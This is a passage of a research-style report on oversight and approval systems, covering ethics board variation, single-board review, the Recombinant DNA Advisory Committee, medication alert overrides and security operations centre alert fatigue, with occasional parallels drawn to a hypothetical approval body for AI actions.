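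In early 2008 OHRP accepted that the hospitals were no longer doing research on human subjects, because they now used the checklist as ordinary care and sent Johns Hopkins only anonymous data. Its legal argument for the suspension was reasonable, but the suspension delayed research on a measure that was probably saving lives.

The opposite mistake, sending a harmless study to the full board, wastes time but rarely gets an institution into trouble. Boards therefore have a reason to choose the heavier review when in doubt.

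### Forty-three boards and one study

In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) describe what happened when they took one observational study, which tested no treatment, to 43 Department of Veterans Affairs primary care clinics. All the clinics applied the same federal rules.

The boards disagreed about how much review the study needed. One exempted it, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required full board review, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals, or more than two years of full-time work for one person.

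The extra reading did little for the participants. Twenty-three boards required sections in the consent form that did not apply to the study. Five required physicians to sign a permission for the use of health information, though the researchers weren't asking them for any. Twelve boards requested changes that would have directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. A board can do this unintentionally. For example, if it requires signed consent forms in an otherwise anonymous study, those forms may be the only record of who took part. Green and colleagues concluded that the system wasted time and reduced protection.

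This evidence comes from one study, described by people who had suffered the delays. Observational studies also pose few real dangers for boards to find, and a drug trial might have benefited more from 43 reviews. But the study itself can't explain the differences between the boards, since they all reviewed the same one.

Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013) reported a milder case in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*. Of 14 boards that handled a study on improving care, 12 used expedited review and two held a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent. The boards took an average of 14 days to approve the study, but researchers at each site took an average of 45 days to submit it. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and differing readings of the rules caused some of that delay. About three-quarters of the total time passed before the boards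 received the study, so faster reviews would have made little difference.

Some differences between boards are justified. Speers, quoted in *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials*, separates necessary variation, which reflects the different patients an institution serves, from variation that arises because boards don't know the regulations well. She attributes disagreements about exemption and expedited review mostly to poor knowledge of the regulations. She had also seen expedited reviews take longer than full-board ones. A full board works to a meeting date, while a single reviewer can put off a review.

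The problem also occurs outside the United States. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* (McCausland, Haigh and colleagues, 2024) describes the burden of applying to many local committees for an Irish study of ageing among people with intellectual disabilities.

### Separate approvals and joint approval

Unlike a committee of states, each of the 43 boards decided only for its own site. When one board rejected the study, the other clinics could still go ahead. Under a consensus rule, that refusal would have stopped the study everywhere. Even without the refusal, every clinic would have had to wait 798 days for the last approval, a much worse case of the slowest-member delay calculated earlier.

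An AI approval body could let each state decide for itself only when an action's effects stay within that state's borders. In the power-grid example, each of the four countries could accept or refuse the fix for its own grid. Releasing a model's weights affects every country, so refusing would not protect a state.

European drug trials had a similar problem. Under a 2001 directive, a company that wanted to run a trial in several EU countries had to apply to each country's regulator and ethics committee. In 2012 the European Commission said applications had fallen by 25% between 2007 and 2011, and that the average delay before a trial started had grown by 90%, to 152 days. The directive may not explain all of the fall, because companies were also moving trials to cheaper countries.

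The EU's replacement rules for drug trials took effect in January 2022. A company now files one application, and one country leads the assessment of the drug and the trial's design for all the countries involved. Another country can reject that assessment only on limited grounds, such as the safety of participants. Each country still judges local matters, including consent forms and the suitability of its hospitals.

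### One board for all sites

American regulators went further and had one ethics board decide for all the sites in a study. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, announced in 2016 that it expected the multi-site studies it funded to use a single board. The revised Common Rule has required this for most federally supported multi-site studies since January 2020. Institutions cannot host a study that the board has refused, though they can still decline one it has approved.

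The main justification was that repeated reviews of the same study caused delay and duplicated work. In *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed the same requirement for the trials it regulates. The FDA expected earlier starts, lower costs and less work reconciling the boards' different decisions. In February 2026, its rules still made using a single board optional, according to *Cooperative research* in the Code of Federal Regulations.

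The evidence that single boards save time is weaker than the case for them suggests. In one of the better comparisons, made in 2010 before the requirement, Todd Wagner and colleagues estimated that hospitals using the National Cancer Institute's central board got approval about 34 days sooner than others and spent about six fewer staff hours per study. The savings did not yet cover the cost of running the central board. Hospitals chose whether to use it, so those that did may have been faster anyway.

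Using a single review board also creates some new work. *A Blueprint for the Conduct of Large, Multisite Trials in Telemedicine* says that a single board may speed up approval, but that researchers first have to choose one and persuade the other institutions to give up their own reviews. The institutions and the board then have to agree in writing on who is responsible for what.

It is also unclear how using a single board affects the protection of participants, and several experts and boards told GAO that they didn't know. GAO interviewed five boards based at universities, hospitals and similar institutions. Four of them routinely visited research sites at their own institutions and also served as the single board for other institutions, but none of the four routinely visited those other sites. Two said they relied on local staff to report problems. One careful review can be as good as 43,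 but the board that does it knows less about what happens afterwards.

### The end of yearly re-review

Boards used to re-examine nearly all ongoing studies at least once a year. Under the revised Common Rule, studies that qualify for expedited review generally no longer need this yearly review. Riskier studies stop needing it once researchers are only analysing data or collecting results from patients' ordinary care.

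Under the old rule, a minimal-risk study that lasted five years needed an initial review and four yearly re-reviews. The change can remove up to four of these five reviews, but the share of review time saved is smaller because many re-reviews were brief. FDA-regulated drug and device trials still need a yearly re-review, even if they went through expedited review.

The revision was meant to reduce paperwork for boards and researchers while strengthening protection of participants. Supporters could argue that reviewing a harmless survey again rarely finds problems and takes board members' time away from dangerous trials. The risk is that a study departs from what the board approved and nobody notices. Researchers must still report unexpected problems and get approval before changing a study, but the board now depends more on their honesty. The board can still require yearly reviews for a particular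 study if it records why.

### Boards that compete for customers

Some boards are independent companies that charge for reviews. In 2021 they made up 2% of American boards but reviewed 48% of the research on new drugs in the FDA data that GAO analysed, up from 25% in 2012. The 2021 share may be unusually high because the pandemic had slowed research at universities and hospitals. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, did about 92% of the independent boards' reviews, or roughly 44% of the total. A regulator would find it hard to suspend either company the way the UN carbon-credit board suspended its largest auditors.

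Independent boards are probably faster than boards attached to institutions. Two independent boards told GAO that final approval took about three weeks, while two institutional boards reported about 18 weeks. Four boards are far too few for a reliable comparison. A larger 2019 survey found that full-board approval took about 25 days at government boards and 44 at university boards, but it gave no average for independent boards.

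Ethics review can be fast without being careless. Independent boards can pay their members and often meet at least once a week, whereas university boards rely mostly on unpaid staff with other jobs. University boards also spend time trying to improve a study's design, which goes beyond protecting its participants.

Critics worry about these boards' incentives because a company that wants its trial approved can choose the board and pays for the review. The carbon-credit auditors have the same conflict of interest. Most of the experts GAO interviewed were concerned that the pursuit of profit or speed had made private-equity-backed boards less attentive to harm. Senator Warren's office (2023) said the private equity takeover had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight.

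In 2009, GAO investigators tested three independent boards by sending them a study of a medical device that did not exist. One board approved it and later closed. The test showed that a bad study could get through, but not that independent boards are worse than university boards, because GAO did not test any university boards.

Members of university boards have conflicts too, since their employers earn money from research. In a 2015 survey of academic board members, a quarter of those with a conflict of interest said they had voted on a study affected by that conflict. The independent boards in GAO's sample had some protections, such as rules against members owning shares in the company and against sales staff attending board meetings.

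Regulators can't say which kind of board protects people better. Neither OHRP nor FDA has assessed whether reviews are effective, partly because there is no validated way to measure it. Boards mostly track measures such as turnaround time and customer satisfaction. OHRP aims for three or four routine inspections a year. FDA averaged 133 a year, and at that rate it would need about 11 years to inspect all 1,481 boards it oversees. Each inspection covers up to three studies. If a board started approving everything, its turnaround time would improve, and it could be years before an inspector looked at its files.

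### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

Ethics boards review studies one at a time and exempt the safest types. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) went much further with exemptions as scientists learned more about the risks.

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria could escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) that year, and in 1976 NIH issued guidelines that banned some experiments and required laboratory precautions for the rest. A local committee and NIH both had to check each project by researchers with NIH funding. The RAC advised on new or doubtful cases individually.

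NIH exempted five classes of experiment in revised guidelines that took effect in January 1979. One class covered DNA exchanges between species that already swap genes in nature, because repeating such an exchange in a laboratory adds little new risk. By the early 1980s the exemptions also covered most work with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*.

Two pieces of evidence supported the wider exemption. Infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that K-12 could not easily be turned into a dangerous epidemic strain. Researchers then put DNA from a mouse virus into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. The DNA was far less infectious in that form than the virus itself.

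Critics replied that these tests covered only a few of the possible combinations, and that scientists who wanted to use the technique had too much influence over the rules. The government responded to the second complaint in 1978 by enlarging the RAC and adding more members from outside the field. The exempted work caused no known epidemic, so exempting it looks right in hindsight, but it was fair at the time to object that the evidence was thin.

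The RAC later went through the same change with gene therapy, in which doctors insert genes into patients' cells. It examined early trials individually and in public, including the first approved treatment trial, which began in 1990. By the mid-1990s most new trials resembled earlier ones, and FDA was also reviewing them. In 1997 NIH took away the RAC's power to approve trials and left it to discuss unusual ones.

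Two years later, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The RAC had reviewed and approved that trial in 1995, so his death cannot simply be blamed on the lighter system. The investigation that followed found that researchers running trials with the same type of virus had reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events to NIH as promptly as the rules required. Without prompt reports, nobody could have known whether the trials were still safe enough for lighter review.

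NIH nevertheless continued to reduce its review of individual trials. In 2013 the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, recommended that the RAC examine only exceptional trials, because other bodies already reviewed most of the same issues. NIH adopted a version of this in 2016 and ended the RAC's reviews of individual trials in 2019. Some critics regretted the loss of a public forum, since FDA reviews trials largely in private. Gene therapy trials still have to pass review by FDA, an ethics board and a local biosafety committee.

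## Medication alerts in hospitals

Ethics boards usually take days or weeks to review a study. A hospital doctor may get a warning while writing a prescription, with other patients waiting, and can often dismiss it with one click. Hospital software records those clicks, so researchers have far more data on how clinicians respond to alerts than on how board members read files.

### From order to override

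Doctors in most modern hospitals type prescriptions into an order entry system. The software compares each order with the patient's record and a database of drug information. Suppose a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Together the drugs can cause serious bleeding, so if the database lists the pair, a warning interrupts the order. Other alerts concern allergies, duplicate drugs, and doses too high for the patient's weight or kidney function.

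The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert and go ahead anyway. Some systems prompt the doctor for a reason for overriding. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a Japanese hospital where doctors had to enter a password to override an alert. A few alerts are hard stops, which the doctor can't override. In many hospitals a pharmacist then checks the order before a nurse gives the drug.

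The same systems often show reminders about recommended care, such as an overdue flu vaccination. Bedside monitors also sound alarms. Xie, Liu and He (2026) argue in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* that hospitals should treat these alarms separately because they come from different equipment and call for different responses.

Heleen van der Sijs led the introduction of an order entry system at a university hospital in Rotterdam. She writes in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009) that doctors there complained of too many useless alerts and admitted they often overrode them unread.

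### Where the 49–96% figure comes from

The most cited statistic on the subject is that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. It comes from van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. They reviewed 17 papers, only nine of which gave override rates. Some of those rates were:

| Setting | Type of alert | Overridden |
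|---|---|---|
| Birmingham teaching hospital | Serious overdose | 27% |
| Birmingham teaching hospital | Serious drug interaction | 85% |
| Boston teaching hospital | Definite drug allergy | 49–73% |
| Boston primary care | Most severe drug interactions | 89% |
| Boston primary care | Medium-severity drug interactions | 96% |
| Boston primary care | Least severe drug interactions | 85% |
| Montreal primary care | Drug interactions | 35% |

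The range runs from allergy alerts at the low end to medium-severity interaction alerts at the high end. It leaves out Birmingham's serious overdose alerts, which doctors overrode only about a quarter of the time. It also leaves out the Montreal figure, which was probably too low because that system counted some interactions in another category.

The range of 49–96% is the share of alerts that clinicians override. KFF Health News' *Screen Flashes And Pop-Up Reminders* described it as the share they "ignore", but a doctor can read an alert carefully before overriding it.

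Later studies mostly report that clinicians override around 90% of drug interaction alerts. Harvard Medical School's *Don't Bug Me* describes a study in which 2,872 clinicians who prescribed electronically overrode more than 90% of interaction alerts and 77% of allergy alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that between 2019 and 2021, prescribers at another large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions.

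*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review by Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), reports that override rates for interaction alerts are consistently above 90%. This claim is slightly too strong, given the 88.2% figure.

### Too many alerts or the same alert too often

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians override so many alerts. Clinicians may get more information than they can sort through (overload), or they may stop responding to an alert as they get used to it (desensitization). The remedy for overload is to remove useless alerts, whereas hospitals could address desensitization by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

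The researchers used records from 112 primary care clinicians at health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. These clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the alerts. That rate could hardly fall further, so the clearest results are about reminders.

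For each additional reminder a clinician received per visit, on average, the chance of accepting any one of them was 30% lower. This is a relative drop, for example from 20% to 14%. If it held at every volume, extra reminders would soon do more harm than good:

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 9.8% | 0.49 |

This example assumes that extra reminders cause lower acceptance, which the study couldn't establish. It compared clinicians with one another, and those with sicker patients may get more reminders and also have less time to respond to them. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the number of illnesses, but that is a rough measure of a visit's difficulty. They also found that clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit a simple overload theory.

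About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders, and nearly a third of the drug alerts, had already appeared for the same patient that year. Acceptance of reminders was 10% lower for each additional five percentage points in the share of repeats. Clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time had a 99.9% chance of overriding it again for the same patient. Some of these repeat overrides could be sensible, since a doctor who has already weighed the risk for a patient may have no reason to change the decision.

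The number of patients or visits per year made no measurable difference. Being busy may still be harmful, because annual totals mostly reflect how much clinicians work at the health centres, and a part-time doctor can be just as rushed during each visit. The researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

The test of desensitization was small, because only six reminders were introduced during the study and used widely enough to follow over time. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder, and patients who came later in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere.

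Other studies disagree on both explanations. In an experiment that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which is consistent with desensitization. On overload, van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden, though they had few studies to compare. But in a trial of public health messages, the odds that a recipient remembered a message fell by 41% for each extra message per week. The researchers randomized the delivery method (email, fax or text) but not the number of messages, so this too is only a correlation, and it concerns memory rather than action.

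The volume and repetition of alerts probably both reduce attention. The evidence that attention declines steadily over time is more mixed, and any decline may depend on whether the alerts are useful.

The most recent evidence on how alert fatigue feels comes from interviews with 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026, *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*). Some said they no longer noticed certain alerts. Others recognised an alert from its layout and cancelled it without reading the text. A few became more careful after making a mistake, then slipped back into the habit. The researchers did not compare these accounts with what the doctors clicked.

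### The overdose in San Francisco

In July 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease was admitted to the hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. He was supposed to get one pill of the antibiotic Septra, but the order was for 38½ pills because the system treated the dose as milligrams per kilogram of body weight instead of milligrams. Milligrams per kilogram was the default unit for children under 40 kilograms, according to EyeWorld, an eye-care magazine.

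An alert about the overdose appeared after the doctor signed the order. She had a long list of tasks and more sick children to see, and she assumed it was another nuisance alert. Robert Wachter, a UCSF doctor, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*. He writes in the chapter *The Doctor* that nuisance alerts were common, and that even giving a feverish child Tylenol every four hours triggered one.

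UCSF also required a pharmacist to approve every order on the children's service, as Wachter explains in *The Pharmacist*. The pharmacist approved this one. A robot then packed the tablets and sent them to the boy's floor, according to Rough Type, a blog that quotes the book.

The World (2016) describes a nurse who thought a boy's dose seemed high. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. When she scanned the barcode, the system confirmed the dose, and she gave him the pills. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

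The barcode scan checked only that the pills matched the order, so it could not catch a mistake in the order itself. It still reassured a nurse who had been right to worry. In GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), Wachter discusses how readily people defer to technology. The nurse may also have assumed that the doctor and the pharmacist had checked the dose. Members of an approval body could rely on one another in the same way.

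This case is famous because it went so badly, and it isn't evidence of how often ignored alerts lead to harm. But it isn't unique: AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety website, describes a resident who overrode an alert about an excessive dose of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug. The order had defaulted to three doses a day, and the patient suffered temporary poisoning. The hospital then changed the default to one dose a day. Better defaults could have prevented both errors without anyone having to read an alert.

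### When overriding is the right decision

An override shows only that the doctor went ahead with the order, which may well have been the right decision. In two of the studies reviewed by van der Sijs and colleagues, 36.5% and 39% of the alerts were false alarms. Even valid alerts often didn't require a change. In one study, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts. The patient might have taken the drug combination safely before, or there might have been no good alternative.

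Patients suffered harm after 2.3% to 6% of overrides in the three studies that measured this. Some of that harm would have happened anyway, because drugs have side effects even when doctors prescribe them correctly. Two of the studies checked whether the harm was preventable. One found preventable harm after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none. At a rate of 0.8%, a hospital with 50,000 overrides a year would have 400 preventable injuries.

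Whether an override is appropriate depends heavily on the type of alert. Nanji and colleagues studied nearly 340,000 overrides by hospital clinicians over three years, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019). Nearly all overrides of alerts about duplicate drugs and allergies were appropriate, but most overrides of alerts about a patient's age or poor kidney function were not. A single hospital-wide override rate would not show this difference.

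Doctors may also follow an alert's advice and still override it. In the Saudi study, the most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. If they did what they said, about 60% of the overrides were at least partly a response to the alert. But doctors may choose a respectable reason just to close the alert.

### What to measure instead

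Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 alerts, 100 of which are for orders that the doctor should change. In the first hospital, doctors change exactly those 100 orders. In the second, they change 100 harmless orders and go ahead with all the dangerous ones. Both hospitals have an override rate of 90%, but the alerts protect patients only in the first.

To tell the two apart, somebody has to examine the patients' records and judge which orders needed changing. The hospital can then calculate the share of dangerous orders that doctors changed, and the share of overrides that were mistakes. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts, too many to review by hand, but a random sample of each type would be enough for a useful estimate. An approval body could test its members the same way, by having independent experts re-examine a sample of approved requests.

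Pharmacists already do some of this work. At the teaching hospital with the 88.2% override rate, they reviewed overrides of very severe interaction alerts and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. Doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, so every 1,000 reviews led to about 25 changed prescriptions. That is a lot of reading for each change, but some of the 25 patients may have avoided serious harm. The low rate also suggests that most of the overrides were reasonable, unless the pharmacists had alert fatigue themselves.

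Hospitals also need to know which dangerous orders trigger no alert, because override statistics do not include them. In one test using 16 clinically important drug interactions, pharmacy software programs caught between 44% and 88% of the dangerous prescriptions, according to van der Sijs and colleagues.

Measuring fatigue itself probably requires asking clinicians about it, as Newton and colleagues recommend. Some of the doctors they interviewed found it tiring to read and interpret alerts properly, so a conscientious doctor could be exhausted by alerts and still have a low override rate. Others said that an alert they dismissed within seconds had still been a useful prompt.

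### Sorting alerts by severity

The best-known evidence for sorting alerts comes from *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009). The study compared 71,350 interaction alerts from two academic hospitals between February 2004 and February 2005. Both hospitals used the same service to check for interactions, but only one displayed alerts differently according to severity.

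| Alerts that doctors complied with | Hospital with tiers | Hospital without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| All interaction alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% does not show that doctors read the alerts, because the hospital had made the most severe ones hard stops, which doctors had to obey whether or not they had read them. A hard stop works like the technical gate described earlier for an AI system's reserved actions. It is reliable if the rule behind it is right, but it also blocks a forbidden drug combination for the occasional patient who needs it. The Birmingham hospital, for example, did not let doctors override penicillin allergy alerts, even though allergy records are often incomplete or wrong.

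The moderately severe alerts are a fairer test of attention. On these alerts, the hospital with tiered alerts had nearly three times the compliance rate. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation of the results, attributes this to fewer interruptions causing less fatigue. That is plausible, but the study compared two hospitals rather than one hospital before and after a change, so differences in staff or patients could explain some of the gap.

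Severity labels alone may not help. When van der Sijs added a level of seriousness to the text of alerts, doctors were better informed but overrode more of them. This could be a good result if they mainly overrode the minor ones. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that its expert panel reached no consensus on the number of severity levels or their names. One panelist argued that an interaction should count as more severe if doctors have an easy alternative, because there is then less reason to accept the risk.

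### Removing useless alerts

After a children's hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts, the share that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%, according to a study that Ancker and colleagues cite. The acceptance rate therefore doubled, from 7% to 14%, but this doesn't prove that the pharmacists became more attentive. If they had been accepting 70 out of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would then accept 70 out of 500, or 14%, without changing their behaviour. The removal would still have saved them 500 interruptions.

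A few rules can cause much of the alert overload. At the teaching hospital with 38,409 very severe alerts, 49.8% were for patients prescribed two particular kinds of blood thinner. Many of these were false alarms because the software checked for overlapping prescriptions over too long a period. Fixing that rule might help more than training.

Repeated alerts are another obvious candidate for removal. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the study that Harvard described, the odds that clinicians accepted an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had taken the drug before. A hospital could suppress the alert for such patients, much as an approval body could pre-authorize an action it has already approved many times. The hospital would need to show the alert again if something relevant changed, such as the patient's kidney function.

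Turning off an alert for everyone is riskier. Van der Sijs asked doctors and pharmacists whether the hospital could safely turn off 24 frequently overridden interaction alerts, and found limited opportunities to do so. An alert that a kidney specialist never needs may still help a surgeon. Frequent overrides are a good reason to review an alert, but don't justify removing it on their own. According to AHRQ PSNet, researchers who examined antibiotic prescriptions with overridden alerts found that many overdoses had reached patients and caused symptoms. They used the same review to find and remove some useless alerts.

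### Requiring a reason

Requiring doctors to explain each override is meant to make them reconsider and to tell the pharmacist why they went ahead. The evidence that this works is weak. Grizzle and colleagues found that more than 70% of overrides in one set of records were for critical interactions, and that 53% of providers gave no clinical justification, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011). The study judged the quality of the reasons but did not test whether asking for them made prescribing safer. Typing them also takes time that doctors could spend on the next alert.

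Doctors' reasons for overriding alerts are more useful if somebody follows them up. If a doctor promises to monitor a patient, the hospital can check later whether anyone ordered the test. Van der Sijs did a similar check on overridden alerts about drug combinations that can disturb the heart's rhythm, looking at whether the patients then had an electrocardiogram.

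## Alert triage in security operations centres

Analysts in security operations centres also describe becoming numb to alerts, even though reading alerts is their job and not an interruption to other work, as a medication alert is for a doctor.

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack. Some organisations run their own, and others hire a company to do it.

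### From detection tool to investigator

Suppose a laptop in an accounts department starts sending large files to an unfamiliar server abroad at three in the morning. An intrusion detection system compares the traffic with signatures, patterns typical of known attacks, and produces an alert if it finds a match. A central system collects this alert along with alerts and activity logs from other tools. If the same laptop also had a run of failed logins that night, a correlation rule can combine the alert and the failed logins into one alarm with a higher priority.

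A first-line analyst then decides whether the alarm is real. The analyst usually follows a playbook, a written list of steps for that kind of alarm, and looks up who owns the laptop, what it normally does and whether anything has changed. If there is a harmless explanation, such as a newly installed backup program, the analyst closes the alarm. Otherwise the analyst passes it to an incident responder, who investigates in depth and tries to contain the attack. Analysts at hired firms may lack the authority to cut off a connection, in which case they can only notify the customer and wait.

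Security operations centres can receive far more alerts than their analysts can read. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners, of whom 45% received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day. Others, at large organisations with fewer than 20 analysts, received more than 100,000. If 20 analysts shared 100,000 alerts over an eight-hour shift, each would have less than six seconds per alert. Even 4,500 alerts a day would occupy about 94 full-time analysts at ten minutes per alert, according to SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a commercially sponsored paper. Centres therefore have to combine or discard most alerts before a person sees them.

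### True alarms with harmless causes

After the survey, Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 people at seven centres, five in the United Kingdom, one in Bulgaria and one in India. They recruited participants through professional contacts rather than at random, and most of the centres belonged to security companies, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

The 99% in the study's title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false positives. The figure does not show the distinction other interviewees drew between false alarms, where nothing relevant to security happened, and benign triggers. A benign trigger is a true alarm, in which the tool detected what it was built to detect, but the activity was legitimate or the organisation had decided to tolerate it.

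Outdated versions of Java, a programming platform, are a typical benign trigger. The tool correctly reports that a computer runs a version with known security flaws, but many companies keep old versions for business reasons, so the same alarm arrives in large numbers. One customer, by contrast, set off a false alarm each time it sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data. The analysts couldn't turn off the signature, since it also detected real attacks.

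Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the supposed false positives were benign triggers, meaning real detections of harmless activity. They based this on what a few experienced people said, not on a count of alarms. If it is right, a more accurate detector would remove only a small part of the load. To judge the remaining alarms, analysts need local knowledge, such as whether two companies have just merged or whether a customer's staff work on Fridays. One team investigated strange network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool, which neither they nor the networking team sitting next to them had known about.

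The distinction may also partly explain why studies disagree about false positives. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) reported from interviews that practitioners did not see false positives as a significant problem. In the 2022 survey, 14 of 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. An analyst who counts benign triggers as correct alarms would report few false positives but could still be overwhelmed by alerts.

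Volume is only one of the causes. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) also lists understaffing, poor training, long hours, a lack of unified tools and unclear rules for escalating cases. Incentives also contribute. Analysts at hired firms told Alahmadi and colleagues that they sent customers nearly anything suspicious because they feared looking incompetent or incurring fines. But some centres judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals.

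Analysts seem to cope by rationing their attention. Soliman, Mikkelesen and Seljåsen (2025) interviewed 12 analysts at five centres for *Security Operations Centers and the Battle between Mindfulness and Mindlessness* and found that they switched between handling alerts carefully and handling them automatically to get through the work. This is sensible if they can tell in advance which alerts deserve care.

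A field study suggests that analysts often can't explain how they tell real alarms from false ones. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports that 12 employees of one centre, shown actual alarms from their own workplace, judged 83% of them correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. With 12 people, the 83% is a rough figure, and how good it is depends on the share of alarms that were real. If only one in 100 were real, an analyst who called them all false would be right 99% of the time. The lack of correct justifications is a bigger problem for supervisors, who can't distinguish a sound judgement from a lucky guess by reading the case notes.

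### The Target breach

In late 2013, attackers stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, along with contact details for up to 70 million customers. Writers on security often cite the case as an example of alert fatigue. The fullest official account is *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee.

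The attackers apparently got in with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor that had access to Target's network for billing. They put one program on the tills to copy card details and another on an internal server to send the data out.

| Date in 2013 | What the attackers did | What warned Target |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Entered the network | No reported warning |
| 15–28 November | Infected a small number of tills | Symantec's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server around the 28th |
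| 30 November | Had infected most tills, and installed the program for sending data out | FireEye's detection system raised urgent alerts |
| 2–3 December | Updated that program twice and began sending data out | FireEye raised more alerts |
| 12 December | Still had access | The US Justice Department contacted Target |
| 15 December | Lost access | Target confirmed the breach and removed most of the malware |

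The first FireEye alerts came about two days before any data is known to have left the network, and twelve days before the Justice Department's call. The alerts identified the outside servers the program would send the data to. If Target had acted on 30 November, it could probably have prevented most of the theft.

According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's security centre in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it to the centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. The first-line analysts had therefore identified the right alarm, and the failure came at the next level. The Senate Commerce Committee staff refer only to Target's "security team", so it is unclear from their account who in Minneapolis saw the alarm or what they made of it.

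FireEye's software could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had switched that function off. According to *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a post on a website that tracks data breaches, experts quoted by Reuters said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the software sometimes mistook harmless data for malware and could halt email and web traffic. Automatic deletion might not have ended the attack, since the intruders already had access and could have tried another version of their program.

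The reason nobody followed up on the alert at Target remains uncertain. Its generic name, "malware.binary", did not suggest card theft. The Senate staff thought that Target's team could have dismissed it as a false positive if the system often raised alarms, but they did not know how often it did, so nobody can say whether the team was overloaded. The team may instead have distrusted a tool installed only months earlier, or misunderstood who was responsible for acting.

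The staff also relied on press reports and outside analyses, and they wrote before Target finished its own forensic investigation. Much of their account of the ignored FireEye alerts comes from one *Bloomberg Businessweek* article.

Overload is a better fit for the breach at Neiman Marcus, another American retailer. The attackers set off almost 60,000 alarms, which staff took for false positives, according to the same breach-tracking website.

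### Tuning, grouping and automatic closure

Centres have three usual ways to reduce the number of alarms that people read. Each can hide an attack.

Tuning means changing a rule so that it stops reacting to known harmless activity. For the drop tables, an engineer could make the signature ignore the page that sells them, but an attacker who used that page would then go unnoticed. Suppressing the Java alarms is riskier, because those computers really do have the flaws and somebody could exploit them.

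Software can help write these rules. *Effective Noise Reduction in NDR Systems* describes a program that looks for repetitive alerts and suggests filters to the analyst. The analyst still decides whether to adopt each filter, and one good decision can remove thousands of alerts. As in hospitals, though, a frequent alert can still be serious, and somebody has to remove outdated filters.

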